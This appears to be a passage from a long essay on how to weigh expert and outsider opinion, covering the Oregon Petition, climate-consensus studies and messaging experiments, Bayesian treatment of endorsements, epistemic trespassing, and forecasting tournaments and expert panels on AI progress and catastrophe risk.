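### The Oregon Petition

Arthur Robinson, a biochemist who ran a small private institute in Oregon, organised the Oregon Petition in 1998 and again in 2007 to try to show that many scientists doubted the danger. The first mailing contained a letter from Seitz and an article laid out like a paper in the National Academy's journal. The Academy announced that it had nothing to do with the petition and that its journal had not published the article.

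Signers agreed that there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic heating in the foreseeable future. So someone who accepted that humans were warming the planet could honestly sign if they expected moderate harm. The organisers eventually counted 31,487 signatures, 9,029 of them from people with doctorates, and sorted them by field.

| Field | Signatures | Share |
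|---|---|---|
| Engineering and general science | 10,102 | 32% |
| Physics and aerospace | 5,812 | 18% |
| Chemistry | 4,822 | 15% |
| Atmosphere, earth and environment | 3,805 | 12% |
| Medicine | 3,046 | 10% |
| Biology and agriculture | 2,965 | 9% |
| Computing and mathematics | 935 | 3% |

By the organisers' own count, 39 signers were climatologists and 112 were atmospheric scientists, together about one signature in 200. In 2001, *Scientific American* checked a sample of signers who claimed doctorates in climate-related fields and identified 26 of them. Eleven, including only one active climate researcher, still agreed with the petition, and six said they would no longer sign.

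Anyone with a bachelor's degree in science, engineering or medicine could sign the petition. American universities had awarded about 10.6 million such degrees since 1971, so the signers were about 0.3% of those eligible. Most of the other 99.7% probably never saw the petition, though critics sometimes imply that they disagreed with it. The main problem is that the petition didn't count refusals, so its total is compatible with almost any level of support. If only 2% of those graduates had shared Robinson's view, that would have been 212,000 people, nearly seven times the number who signed.

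### Counting specialists instead

Specialists needed a way to record agreement as well as dissent. Oreskes published a count of research papers in 2004, William Anderegg and colleagues ranked individual researchers in 2010, John Cook and colleagues ran a larger count of papers in 2013, and Mark Lynas and colleagues updated that count in 2021.

| Count | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oreskes | 928 abstracts from 1993–2003 | 75% accepted human-caused warming, 25% took no position, none rejected it |
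| Anderegg and colleagues | 1,372 researchers with known views | 97–98% of the most published accepted it |
| Cook and colleagues | 11,944 abstracts from 1991–2011 | 97.1% of those with a position accepted it |
| Lynas and colleagues | 3,000 papers, drawn at random from 88,125 | Four rejected it |

Each method has weaknesses. Anderegg's team collected names mainly from reports and public statements, and about a third of the people on its list were unconvinced. The convinced share reached 97–98% only among the researchers with the most climate publications. About 80% of the unconvinced had published fewer than 20 climate papers, compared with less than 10% of the others. Counting publications is a reasonable way to identify specialists, but sceptics objected that journals might be biased against them, which would partly explain their short publication lists.

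Cook founded Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths, and its volunteers rated the abstracts. Two-thirds of the abstracts took no position on the cause of warming, so the 97% describes the remaining third. Only 64 stated explicitly that humans had caused most of the warming. Most of the others that counted as agreement implied that humans were contributing. As a check, Cook's team asked the papers' authors to rate their own work. The authors rated 2,142 papers and found a position much more often than the volunteers had, but 97% of those positions again counted as agreement.

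The economist Richard Tol published the most detailed criticism in 2014. He argued that Cook's search terms had produced an unrepresentative sample, that tired volunteers had rated papers inconsistently, and that correcting their errors would lower agreement to about 91%. Cook's team replied that Tol's correction assumed the errors ran equally in both directions, which implied the existence of about 300 papers rejecting human-caused warming that nobody could find. The team was right about the arithmetic. Tol had good grounds for criticising the sampling, but he also wrote that he had no doubt the literature overwhelmingly supported human causation, so the dispute was about the quality of one study.

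The counts show that specialists agree on the cause of warming. They do not measure agreement on how harmful warming will be or what governments should do, so they do not directly contradict a petition about catastrophe. In a separate survey of United Nations climate report authors, 88% considered climate change a crisis, a large majority but short of the near-unanimity on the cause of warming.

AI safety researchers could not honestly copy climate science's 97% consensus message, because AI researchers disagree widely about extinction risk. A fair consensus message about AI would have to make a weaker claim, such as that most researchers want safety research to have a higher priority.

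### Does telling people the number work?

In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model, in which people who hear about the scientific consensus first raise their estimate of how many scientists agree. They then become more convinced that climate change is real, human-caused and worrying, and finally more willing to support action. In an experiment on 1,104 Americans, hearing about the consensus raised the average estimate of agreement from about 67% to 80%.

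The legal scholar Dan Kahan objected that people who read the message hardly differed from the control group in their own beliefs or support for action. The proposed chain rested on correlations between the steps. People who think scientists agree tend to support climate policy, but that may be because supporters are more willing to believe that scientists are on their side.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) is the broadest test so far. The researchers recruited 10,527 people, mostly through social media, and assigned them to three groups. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The second also read that 88% agree that climate change is a crisis, and the third read an unrelated message. The table compares the 97% message alone with the unrelated one. Its last column gives each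 effect as the approximate chance that a random reader of the 97% message would give a higher answer than a random reader of the unrelated one. A 50% chance means no effect.

| Outcome | Effect, in standard deviations | Chance of a higher answer |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 63% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 53% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
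| Worry | 0.05 | 51% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The message improved people's understanding of what scientists think, slightly changed their own views, and had no detectable effect on the policies they wanted. Adding the 88% figure did not help. The participants may have been unusually hard to persuade, because 68% had degrees and their average estimate of the consensus was already 85%. The researchers did not test whether the steps of the gateway model cause one another. But if a change in one step produces only a smaller change in the next, a single message would probably have little effect on the last step.

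Critics also fear that consensus messages entrench opponents, who may feel bullied by the figure. Earlier studies disagreed about whether this happens. In 2016 Cook himself and Stephan Lewandowsky found that some strong supporters of free markets in the United States became less convinced of human causation after hearing about the consensus. In the 27-country experiment, people on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, mainly because they had started further from the truth. With the same starting estimate, people on the left would have moved further than people on the right. So distrust seems to weaken the message without reversing it, at least for people reading it alone at a screen.

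Outside an experiment, people also hear the other side. In 2017, van der Linden and colleagues tested how people respond to both the 97% message and the Oregon Petition. The message alone raised Americans' estimates of agreement by about 20 points, and the petition alone lowered them by about 9. People who saw both hardly changed their estimates, so the petition, which had 39 climatologists among its signatories, largely cancelled out a message based on thousands of papers. A detailed advance warning about the petition's flaws, including its fake names and the shortage of climate scientists, preserved about two-thirds of the message's effect. Stecuła and colleagues describe another experiment in which the accurate message worked only if people saw it after the misinformation.

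### Al Gore and the party leaders

Gore's 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* made Oreskes's count famous, according to the website of *Merchants of Doubt*. Gore was an outsider who had studied the subject for decades and mostly relayed what specialists had found. A British judge who reviewed the film in 2007 listed nine errors or exaggerations but accepted that its main scientific claims were sound. But Gore had been the Democratic candidate for president, which gave many Republicans a reason to reject his message regardless of its accuracy.

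In the late 1990s, nearly half of Democrats and nearly half of Republicans told Gallup pollsters that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, looked for the cause using nearly 200 polls and an automated analysis of news coverage. They found that messages from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, and an experiment on 3,000 Americans supported the link. They concluded that Republicans had reacted against Democratic leaders.

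In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecuła argue that there is little evidence that the misinformation campaign directly reached or meaningfully influenced the public. Their account challenges the idea that physicists and oil money turned the public against the science. The campaign was large. Stecuła and colleagues cite an estimate that 91 organisations opposed to climate action had a combined income of just over $900 million a year, though that money funded all their work, not only their work on climate. But after Gore's film, news coverage concentrated on Democratic politicians and gave much less space to the sceptical groups.

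The two explanations are compatible if the physicists influenced politicians, who then influenced voters. Seitz and his colleagues took their case to White House staff, and few voters would have read their report. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that American conservatives who follow the news more closely are more sceptical about climate change but not about evolution, another subject on which scientists agree. This suggests that conservatives got their doubts about climate change, but not about evolution, from political leaders.

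The division began before Gore's film. Jon Krosnick and colleagues polled Americans before and after the Clinton administration, in which Gore was vice-president, campaigned for a climate treaty in the autumn of 1997. Average opinion barely moved, but strong Democrats became more convinced and strong Republicans less so. Gallup's figures also show that most of the gap in 2008 arose because Democrats had moved towards the specialists' view, by far more than Republicans had moved away from it. Gore and his party may therefore have made the public as a whole better informed while making the issue more partisan.

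Democrats also react against their opponents. *Backlash or reinforcement?* found that Donald Trump's first inauguration appeared to strengthen belief in climate change among Democrats and independents, while Republicans' beliefs changed little. If AI follows this pattern, a warning from Bernie Sanders could make Republicans more doubtful about AI risk even if the warning is accurate. Trump's talk of a hoax could likewise make Democrats more certain of the danger without giving them any evidence.

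Messengers from people's own communities may avoid this reaction. *The Messenger Is The Message* (Center for Public Interest Communications, 2015) describes a survey that asked more than 1,700 American adults whom they would trust for guidance on climate solutions. Those who put little trust in scientists and the president relied more on neighbours, colleagues and religious leaders. The survey did not test whether those messengers change anyone's mind, but Stecuła and colleagues report that Republican voters seemed to move closer to the scientific consensus when their own leaders did. Few Republican leaders have tried this. One who did, Congressman Bob Inglis of South Carolina, advocated a carbon tax and lost his primary in 2010.

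## When should an outsider's endorsement change a listener's mind?

Voters who follow their party's leaders on climate change will be right only when the leaders are. A listener who can't check a claim needs some way to tell which messengers are likely to be right, and how much to change their mind after hearing one. Philosophers have discussed the first question since Plato, and probability theory answers the second.

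### What one endorsement is worth

An endorsement is evidence for a claim only if the endorser would have been less likely to make it had the claim been false. The likelihood ratio measures the difference. It is the probability of the endorsement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Listeners should then update their odds as follows:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

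Prior odds are the odds before hearing the endorsement, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A listener who thinks a warning is 5% likely to be true has prior odds of 1 to 19. Suppose a physicist would sign the warning with 60% probability if it were true and 40% if it were false. The listener should multiply the prior odds by the ratio of those probabilities, 1.5, which gives posterior odds of 1.5 to 19, or a probability of about 7%.

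The formula does not include the physicist's brilliance. A genius who would sign any warning is as likely to sign a false one as a true one, so the ratio is 1 and the signature should not change anyone's mind. A habitual sceptic who would sign with 10% probability if the warning were true and 1% if it were false has a ratio of 10, which is enough to raise the same listener's confidence in the warning from 5% to about 34%.

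### Ten signatures

Suppose ten people sign a statement, and each signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If they judged independently, the listener can multiply the ratios. If all ten took their opinion from one book without checking it, their signatures count as a single piece of evidence.

| How the ten signers reached their view | Combined ratio | Belief, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Each judged independently | 58 | 75% |
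| Nine followed the first but checked a little (1.1 each) | 3.5 | 16% |
| All relied on one source | 1.5 | 7% |

Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement is no extra evidence. Even a follower who copies the guru only 40% of the time adds nothing if they are as likely to copy his mistakes as his true beliefs. A second opinion adds evidence if its holder reached it independently, such as through another experiment, or examined the first person's reasons and could have rejected them.

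The famous warnings of 2014 and 2015 belong near the bottom of the table, because the speakers came from a small circle and Gates cited Musk. If any researchers dismissed the danger because their colleagues did, their opinions should also count for less.

### The people who did not sign

Suppose the organisers asked 20 people, each with the physicist's probabilities of signing, and ten signed and ten refused. A refusal is also evidence, with a ratio of 40 to 60, or two-thirds. The ten refusals cancel the ten signatures, so the listener should stay at 5%. If the organisers had asked 15 people and five had refused, the published list would look the same, but the listener's belief should rise to about 29%.

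Organisers who keep asking until they have ten names will eventually get them whether or not the claim is true. A list of signatures is therefore weak evidence unless readers know how many people the organisers asked and how many would have signed even if the claim were false. The Oregon Petition did not count refusals, and an open letter about AI has the same problem if it lists only the people who signed.

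A broad text also pushes the ratio towards 1. LeCun could sign the 2015 letter on AI without believing that AI would escape control.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Listeners can rarely put an exact number on a speaker's ratio, but they can often tell which of two speakers deserves the higher one. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between experts who disagree:

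1. **The experts' arguments.** Laypeople often can't judge technical premises, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman warns that a polished debater can create the same impression without knowing more.
2. **Agreement from other experts.** Numbers count only as far as the experts are independent.
3. **Appraisals by people who can judge expertise.** These include degrees, professional accreditation and work experience.
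4. **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs. Only 5% of the studies that drug companies sponsored reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those that non-profits sponsored.
5. **Track records.** Goldman thinks these may be the best evidence. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see. If someone's predictions keep coming true, a layperson can infer that they know something, without learning how they know it.

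A newspaper reader in 2015 could have applied this list to Hawking, who warned that AI could end the human race, to Russell, who also thought the risk was serious, and to LeCun, who thought it was remote.

| Evidence | Whom it favoured | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Russell and LeCun | Both could argue from how AI systems work, while Hawking relied on other people for that step |
| Agreement | LeCun on timing, Russell on the need for research | Most researchers expected a long wait, but many leading ones signed the letter |
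| Appraisals | Russell and LeCun | Russell co-wrote the standard textbook and LeCun ran Facebook's AI research |
| Interests | Hawking, slightly | LeCun's employer was building AI and Musk's grants supported Russell's work, while Hawking only advised an institute |
| Track record | LeCun, on what neural networks can learn | He had worked on them for decades before they became successful, but nobody had a record on losing control of AI |

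Both specialists do better on the list than Hawking, who even in physics had lost a $100 bet that nobody would find the Higgs boson. The list does not settle the disagreement between Russell and LeCun. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that in cases like this, such cues won't reliably lead laypeople to a better justified judgement. But all three men had signed a letter calling for more research on making AI safe. Since Russell and LeCun disagreed about the danger, their agreement on this narrower claim was the best guidance a reader could get from them.

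### Learning to talk like a specialist

Some outsiders know far more than others. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) distinguished contributory expertise, which is enough to do research in a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with its researchers.

Collins, a sociologist, acquired interactional expertise by spending years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) describes a heated argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project. Collins said the team needed more basic research on noise before it could confidently build detectors four kilometres long. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already taught them enough. The large detectors reached their planned sensitivity in 2005, so Barish seems to have been right.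 Being able to argue like a physicist did not make Collins as good a judge as the project's director.

Collins and Evans suggest that someone who has talked with practitioners but never practised could, in principle, become indistinguishable from them in any test that uses language alone. They doubted this when they began testing it with blind people, and were surprised that they could not find the point at which it failed. Such fluency takes long immersion, though, and they think it would fade without regular contact. A listener can therefore ask whether an outsider has spent years talking with specialists. Hawking's brief remarks about AI give no sign that he had. Karnofsky comes closer, since he changed his mind partly through getting to know machine learning researchers.

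The idea of interactional expertise is easy to abuse, since any well-read commentator can claim to be fluent in a field. Collins and Evans warn against using the term to justify someone's contribution to a technical debate without first establishing that the person has the expertise. *On interactional expertise* objects that Collins's category already puts activists, critics and journalists on the same level as sociologists and some science administrators.

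Collins and Evans also explain why outsiders often sound more certain than specialists. Specialists keep hearing each other's objections, so they are slow to become certain. Everyone else, including scientists in other fields, hears condensed accounts that leave out most of the doubts. An outsider's confidence is therefore poor evidence of knowledge. The early AI warnings fit this pattern only partly, because Hawking hedged with "could" and Musk said he was guessing.

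### Questions that belong to several fields

Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls people "trespassers" when they are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. His first example is Linus Pauling on vitamin C. He thinks trespassing is most common on "hybridized questions", which need evidence or skills from at least two fields. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for instance, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography.

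Whether AI will cause human extinction is also a hybridized question. Hinton and LeCun are trespassing when they answer all of it, though less than Hawking was. Ballantyne recommends that trespassers either learn the other field or give confident answers only to the part their own field covers. They can also say what would follow if specialists in other fields were right.

By this standard, the physicists' expertise supported only the 2014 article's claim about what the laws of physics allow. A reader could reasonably have taken Hawking's word for that step, but had the least need to, because it was the least disputed one in the argument.

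Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer:

- The other field has no relevant evidence, as someone might say of astrology. Outsiders are often too quick to say this about serious fields.
- The trespasser's own evidence settles the question. If it did, the debate would probably have ended.
- The trespasser's skills work equally well in the new field. Psychologists have tested this idea, mostly with discouraging results.

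Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more lenient. They argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than philosophers have recognised, but also need a good sense of how and to whom to defer. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises the question of who gets to draw the boundaries between fields. If AI researchers claimed every question about AI's effects as their own, they would shut out economists who know more about some of those questions.

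A simpler safeguard is for outsiders to say that they are outsiders. In *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, Satta (2022) reports the philosopher Mikkel Gerken's guideline that experts should qualify what they say outside their field when listeners might take it for expert testimony. The Nobel laureates who signed the 2015 climate declaration did this when they wrote that they were not climate experts.

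### Do outsiders see what a field's interests hide?

People in the same field often want the same things, such as grants and good publicity, so they can share a bias. Goldman considers a shared bias more troubling than one person's because laypeople find it harder to detect and because it makes agreement within the field less informative. AI researchers may have had such a bias, since Bengio found it painful to think that his own work might do harm, a difficulty a physicist would not have had.

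The best reply to people who dismiss experts as biased comes from Lewis (2017), who argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that such critics must answer the question "How are you better?" Bias makes experts less reliable, but they may still be more reliable than their critics. Drug companies want favourable results, for example, but these are easier to get with a drug that works, so even their studies contain some information. Critics have interests too, as Musk did when he signed the 2023 letter after registering an AI company. And if one group of experts is compromised, another may still know more than the critic.

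Lewis adds his impression, not based on measurement, that people with a reputation for being right against the experts seem to be right more often than chance would predict but still wrong most of the time. Inadequacy in a field is also easy to imagine. According to *Living in an inadequate world*, sloppy thinkers will detect it "every time [they] go looking for it".

When an outsider points to a specific conflict of interest, listeners have a reason to look for specialists without that conflict, but not to accept the outsider's own estimate. Specialists who speak against their own interests, as Hinton did when he left Google, are even better sources.

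### Does fame show good judgement?

Nobel laureates are usually very able, so we might expect them to reason well about many subjects. Collins and Evans offer some support for this with their idea of "referred expertise". They argue that someone who has done research in one science is better placed to manage a project in a related science than someone who has never done research. By analogy, a physicist might be a good judge of whether an AI laboratory is well run.

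Ballantyne argues that skills become less useful as people move away from the setting in which they learned them. In one study he describes, the psychologist Samuel Wineburg asked historians and high-school students to explain events at the Battle of Lexington from fragmentary and inconsistent documents. Specialists in American history did best, followed by other historians and then the students. The historians' training helped them outside their own period, though less than inside it.

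Other skills transferred even less. Brazilian children who could do sums while selling snacks in the street failed at similar sums on paper in a school setting. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine did not recognise the same problem when it was about warfare.

None of these experiments tested laureates, so they don't show how much a great physicist's opinion on AI is worth, but they suggest that outsiders should demonstrate their judgement in the new field before anyone relies on it. Ballantyne compares them to a classical pianist who claims to play jazz without having studied it, and whose audience would want to hear some before believing the claim. Asking outsiders whether their judgement is sound doesn't help much, because people who know little about a subject also tend to be bad at noticing how little they know.

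### Should laypeople ignore authority and weigh the arguments?

If authority is so unreliable, laypeople might do better to ignore it. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* supports this view, citing evidence that experts are prone to much the same biases as novices and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true.

But laypeople who judge for themselves have those biases too, and they have less information. Lewis gives the example of a student who learns in an introductory economics class that a minimum wage must destroy jobs. In a poll, 38 American economists were fairly evenly divided on whether it would reduce employment among low-skilled workers. All of them knew the textbook argument, so the unconvinced ones probably knew something the student did not. Anyone who finds a decisive argument for or against AI risk should likewise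 check whether specialists on the other side have already heard it.

The people most willing to overrule scientists may be the least prepared to. Ballantyne and Dunning report in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* that dismissive views of scientists were most common among people who lacked basic knowledge of the scientific method.

Lewis goes much further and defends a strong form of epistemic modesty, in which people give their own opinion no more weight than that of any other equally well-placed person. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good at identifying trees and have heard each other's reasons. An onlooker who knew only this would settle on 60%, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because they have no better reason than the onlooker to favour one of them over the other. Averaging helps more in larger groups.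 If people's errors are independent and scatter evenly around the truth, the average of 100 guesses has about a tenth of the typical error of one guess.

Lewis himself discusses several objections:

- **It seems to defeat itself.** Most of the people to whom a modest person might defer reject strong modesty. Lewis answers by exempting modesty from its own rule, which he admits is inelegant.
- **It can stop progress.** If everyone deferred, nobody would discover that the experts were wrong. Lewis replies that researchers can pursue an unpopular idea while accepting that it will probably fail.
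- **It can count opinions twice.** If Beatrice moves to 60% and reports only that figure, the next person to take an average will count part of Adam's opinion again. Lewis suggests that people give both their own reading of the evidence and the estimate they reach after considering others. Hinton did so when he gave two figures for the risk from AI.

Choosing the right experts is harder. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether a vastly more powerful explosive was possible. Explosives specialists would generally have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. The listener would have needed some understanding of the subject to see that the question was really about physics, but deferring to experts was supposed to make that understanding unnecessary.

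AI risk presents the same difficulty, because superforecasters and specialists in existential risk gave very different median estimates of the chance of extinction, though both were below 5%. Lewis's rule is to have little confidence in any answer when experts disagree, so a modest reader who could not choose between the two groups would accept any figure between their estimates only tentatively. But that reader would still need a much better reason than a celebrity's signature to raise their estimate to 60%.

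## Which ways of relying on experts produce calibrated beliefs?

Superforecasters put the extinction risk from AI much lower than specialists do. A reader deciding which estimate to trust might ask which group has been right more often. Psychologists have scored experts' predictions since the 1980s. On the questions closest to AI extinction risk, they have found small differences in accuracy between kinds of expert and larger gains from combining many people's opinions.

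### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, published *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). It compares those predictions with prices on the betting market Polymarket for four US Senate races the day before the November 2026 elections. The Democrat won all four.

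| State | Superforecasters' chance of a Democratic win | Brier score | Polymarket's chance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 0.230 | 43% | 0.325 |
| Kansas | 55% | 0.203 | 53% | 0.221 |
| Ohio | 85% | 0.023 | 74% | 0.068 |
| Michigan | 84% | 0.026 | 75% | 0.063 |
| Average | | 0.120 | | 0.169 |

The superforecasters did better in all four, but Polymarket was closer in Maine and Nebraska. Across all 16 races the gap was smaller, 0.086 against 0.101, assuming the Democrat also won an undecided race in Alaska. The results were also not independent, because a forecaster who leaned slightly towards the Democrats everywhere would have scored well without knowing anything about Iowa.

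The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honesty. Someone who believes that an event is 70% likely expects to score 0.21 by saying so, but 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%. The score also rewards knowledge. Suppose it rains on 40 of every 100 days. A forecaster who says 40% every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella, and it scores 0.24. Another forecaster says 70% on 50 of the days, 35 of which are rainy, and 10% on the other 50, 5 of which are rainy. This forecaster is also calibrated but scores 0.15, because the forecasts help distinguish wet days from dry ones.

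This method fails for human extinction. Suppose one person gives a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 0.38%. If people are still alive in 2101, the first scores 0.0009 and the second about 0.00001, where lower is better. The second forecaster would win even if the first estimate had been more reasonable, because survivors can only record one of the two outcomes. Someone who had said 0% would get a perfect score. A fair test would need something like a hundred comparable civilisations, of which the first forecaster would expect three to die out and the second none or one.

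### Tetlock and the famous experts

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He spent about two decades collecting more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

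A typical question offered three possible futures, such as a country's debt rising, falling or staying about the same. The experts did little better than someone who gave each future a one-in-three chance, and worse than simple formulas that projected recent trends. Events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. They forecast about as well outside their specialty as within it, but this may not apply to outsiders judging AI, because these were professionals who followed world affairs closely and none of them had to predict the behaviour of a technology they had never studied.

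Tetlock found that the experts journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues and tended to make worse forecasts. Many of them explained everything with one big idea, which makes for a clear interview, but such people forecast less accurately than those who drew on several ideas. Journalists may choose confident people, or regular appearances may make people more confident.

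These experts were mostly famous for work on politics and economics, so we cannot infer from the finding how accurate a physicist would be about AI. It does suggest that fame is not a sign of good judgement, even when famous people stay within their own field.

Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011, his team found that some amateurs were consistently accurate in predicting events up to roughly a year away. The team called the top 2% superforecasters.

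### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The figures of 3% and 0.38% came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In the tournament, 89 experts in subjects relevant to existential risk and 80 superforecasters made forecasts, argued with each other and revised their answers. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

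Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap on AI, according to Longterm Wiki. If one group had simply lacked a fact that the other knew, the discussion should have brought them closer. They may instead have disagreed about how far to trust a long argument that nobody can test. The institute later brought together 22 people who were even further apart. The worried participants gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most, which at least gives them forecasts they can score.

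By 2025, researchers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
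| The score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on green technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in whatever technology they study, which was right for AI but wrong for carbon capture.

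Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Experience in a field and experience in forecasting therefore both seem to have helped. The median of many participants' forecasts was also about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

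Individual participants still did not beat a rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. But it would predict no catastrophe every year until one occurred, so its success is not evidence about the risk of extinction.

The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so readers cannot yet use track records to decide which group to believe. More answers are due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would, and experts gave 9%.

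EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, in which events generally happened about as often as the crowds predicted. But Blizovsky (2026), writing for the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports that the crowds overestimated the chances of events in conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections.

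Lowering forecasts about technology in response would have made the tournament's AI forecasts worse. The direction of the errors can vary even within AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters in an earlier contest had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of relevant publications.

### A panel that answers every month

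The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters every month. Its first white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. An OpenAI model has since solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem. This happened so long before the deadline that the experts were probably too cautious, though one success does not show that 60% was a bad forecast.

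They were also cautious about a shorter period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that began on 20 April 2026. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. On 8 May, the testing organisation METR reported that one of Anthropic's models had reached 3.1 hours.

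The same survey repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months. Debate had done little to narrow the gap in the 2022 tournament. New evidence may therefore bring the groups' views closer together than argument does, though the tournament and the survey used different questions.

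In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

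| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

When no speed of AI progress was specified, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The institute contrasts these figures with Dario Amodei's estimate of 25%, which it describes as the chance of human extinction within a few decades. The 2% figure may be too low, given the panel's own answers. If experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe several times more likely, and they keep underestimating progress, they should probably raise their overall estimate. But progress on software tasks can exceed forecasts without AI progress overall being close to the rapid scenario.

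The panel also shows how much a question's wording matters. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. The institute also corrected its description of an earlier question after a reader complained that the description misrepresented what panellists had said.

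In the newest wave, from June and July, the panel forecast benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. The same experts expect rapid progress to bring both large benefits and greater danger, which someone who read only an open letter about extinction would not learn.

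AI systems may soon make such forecasts much cheaper. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. A team of all 274 bots did much worse. The institute has also begun publishing AI models' estimates of catastrophic risk. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks researchers still need to learn how well these systems handle less traditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. The panel's catastrophe estimates involve such a question because they depend on the speed of AI progress.

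### How the climate panel words uncertainty

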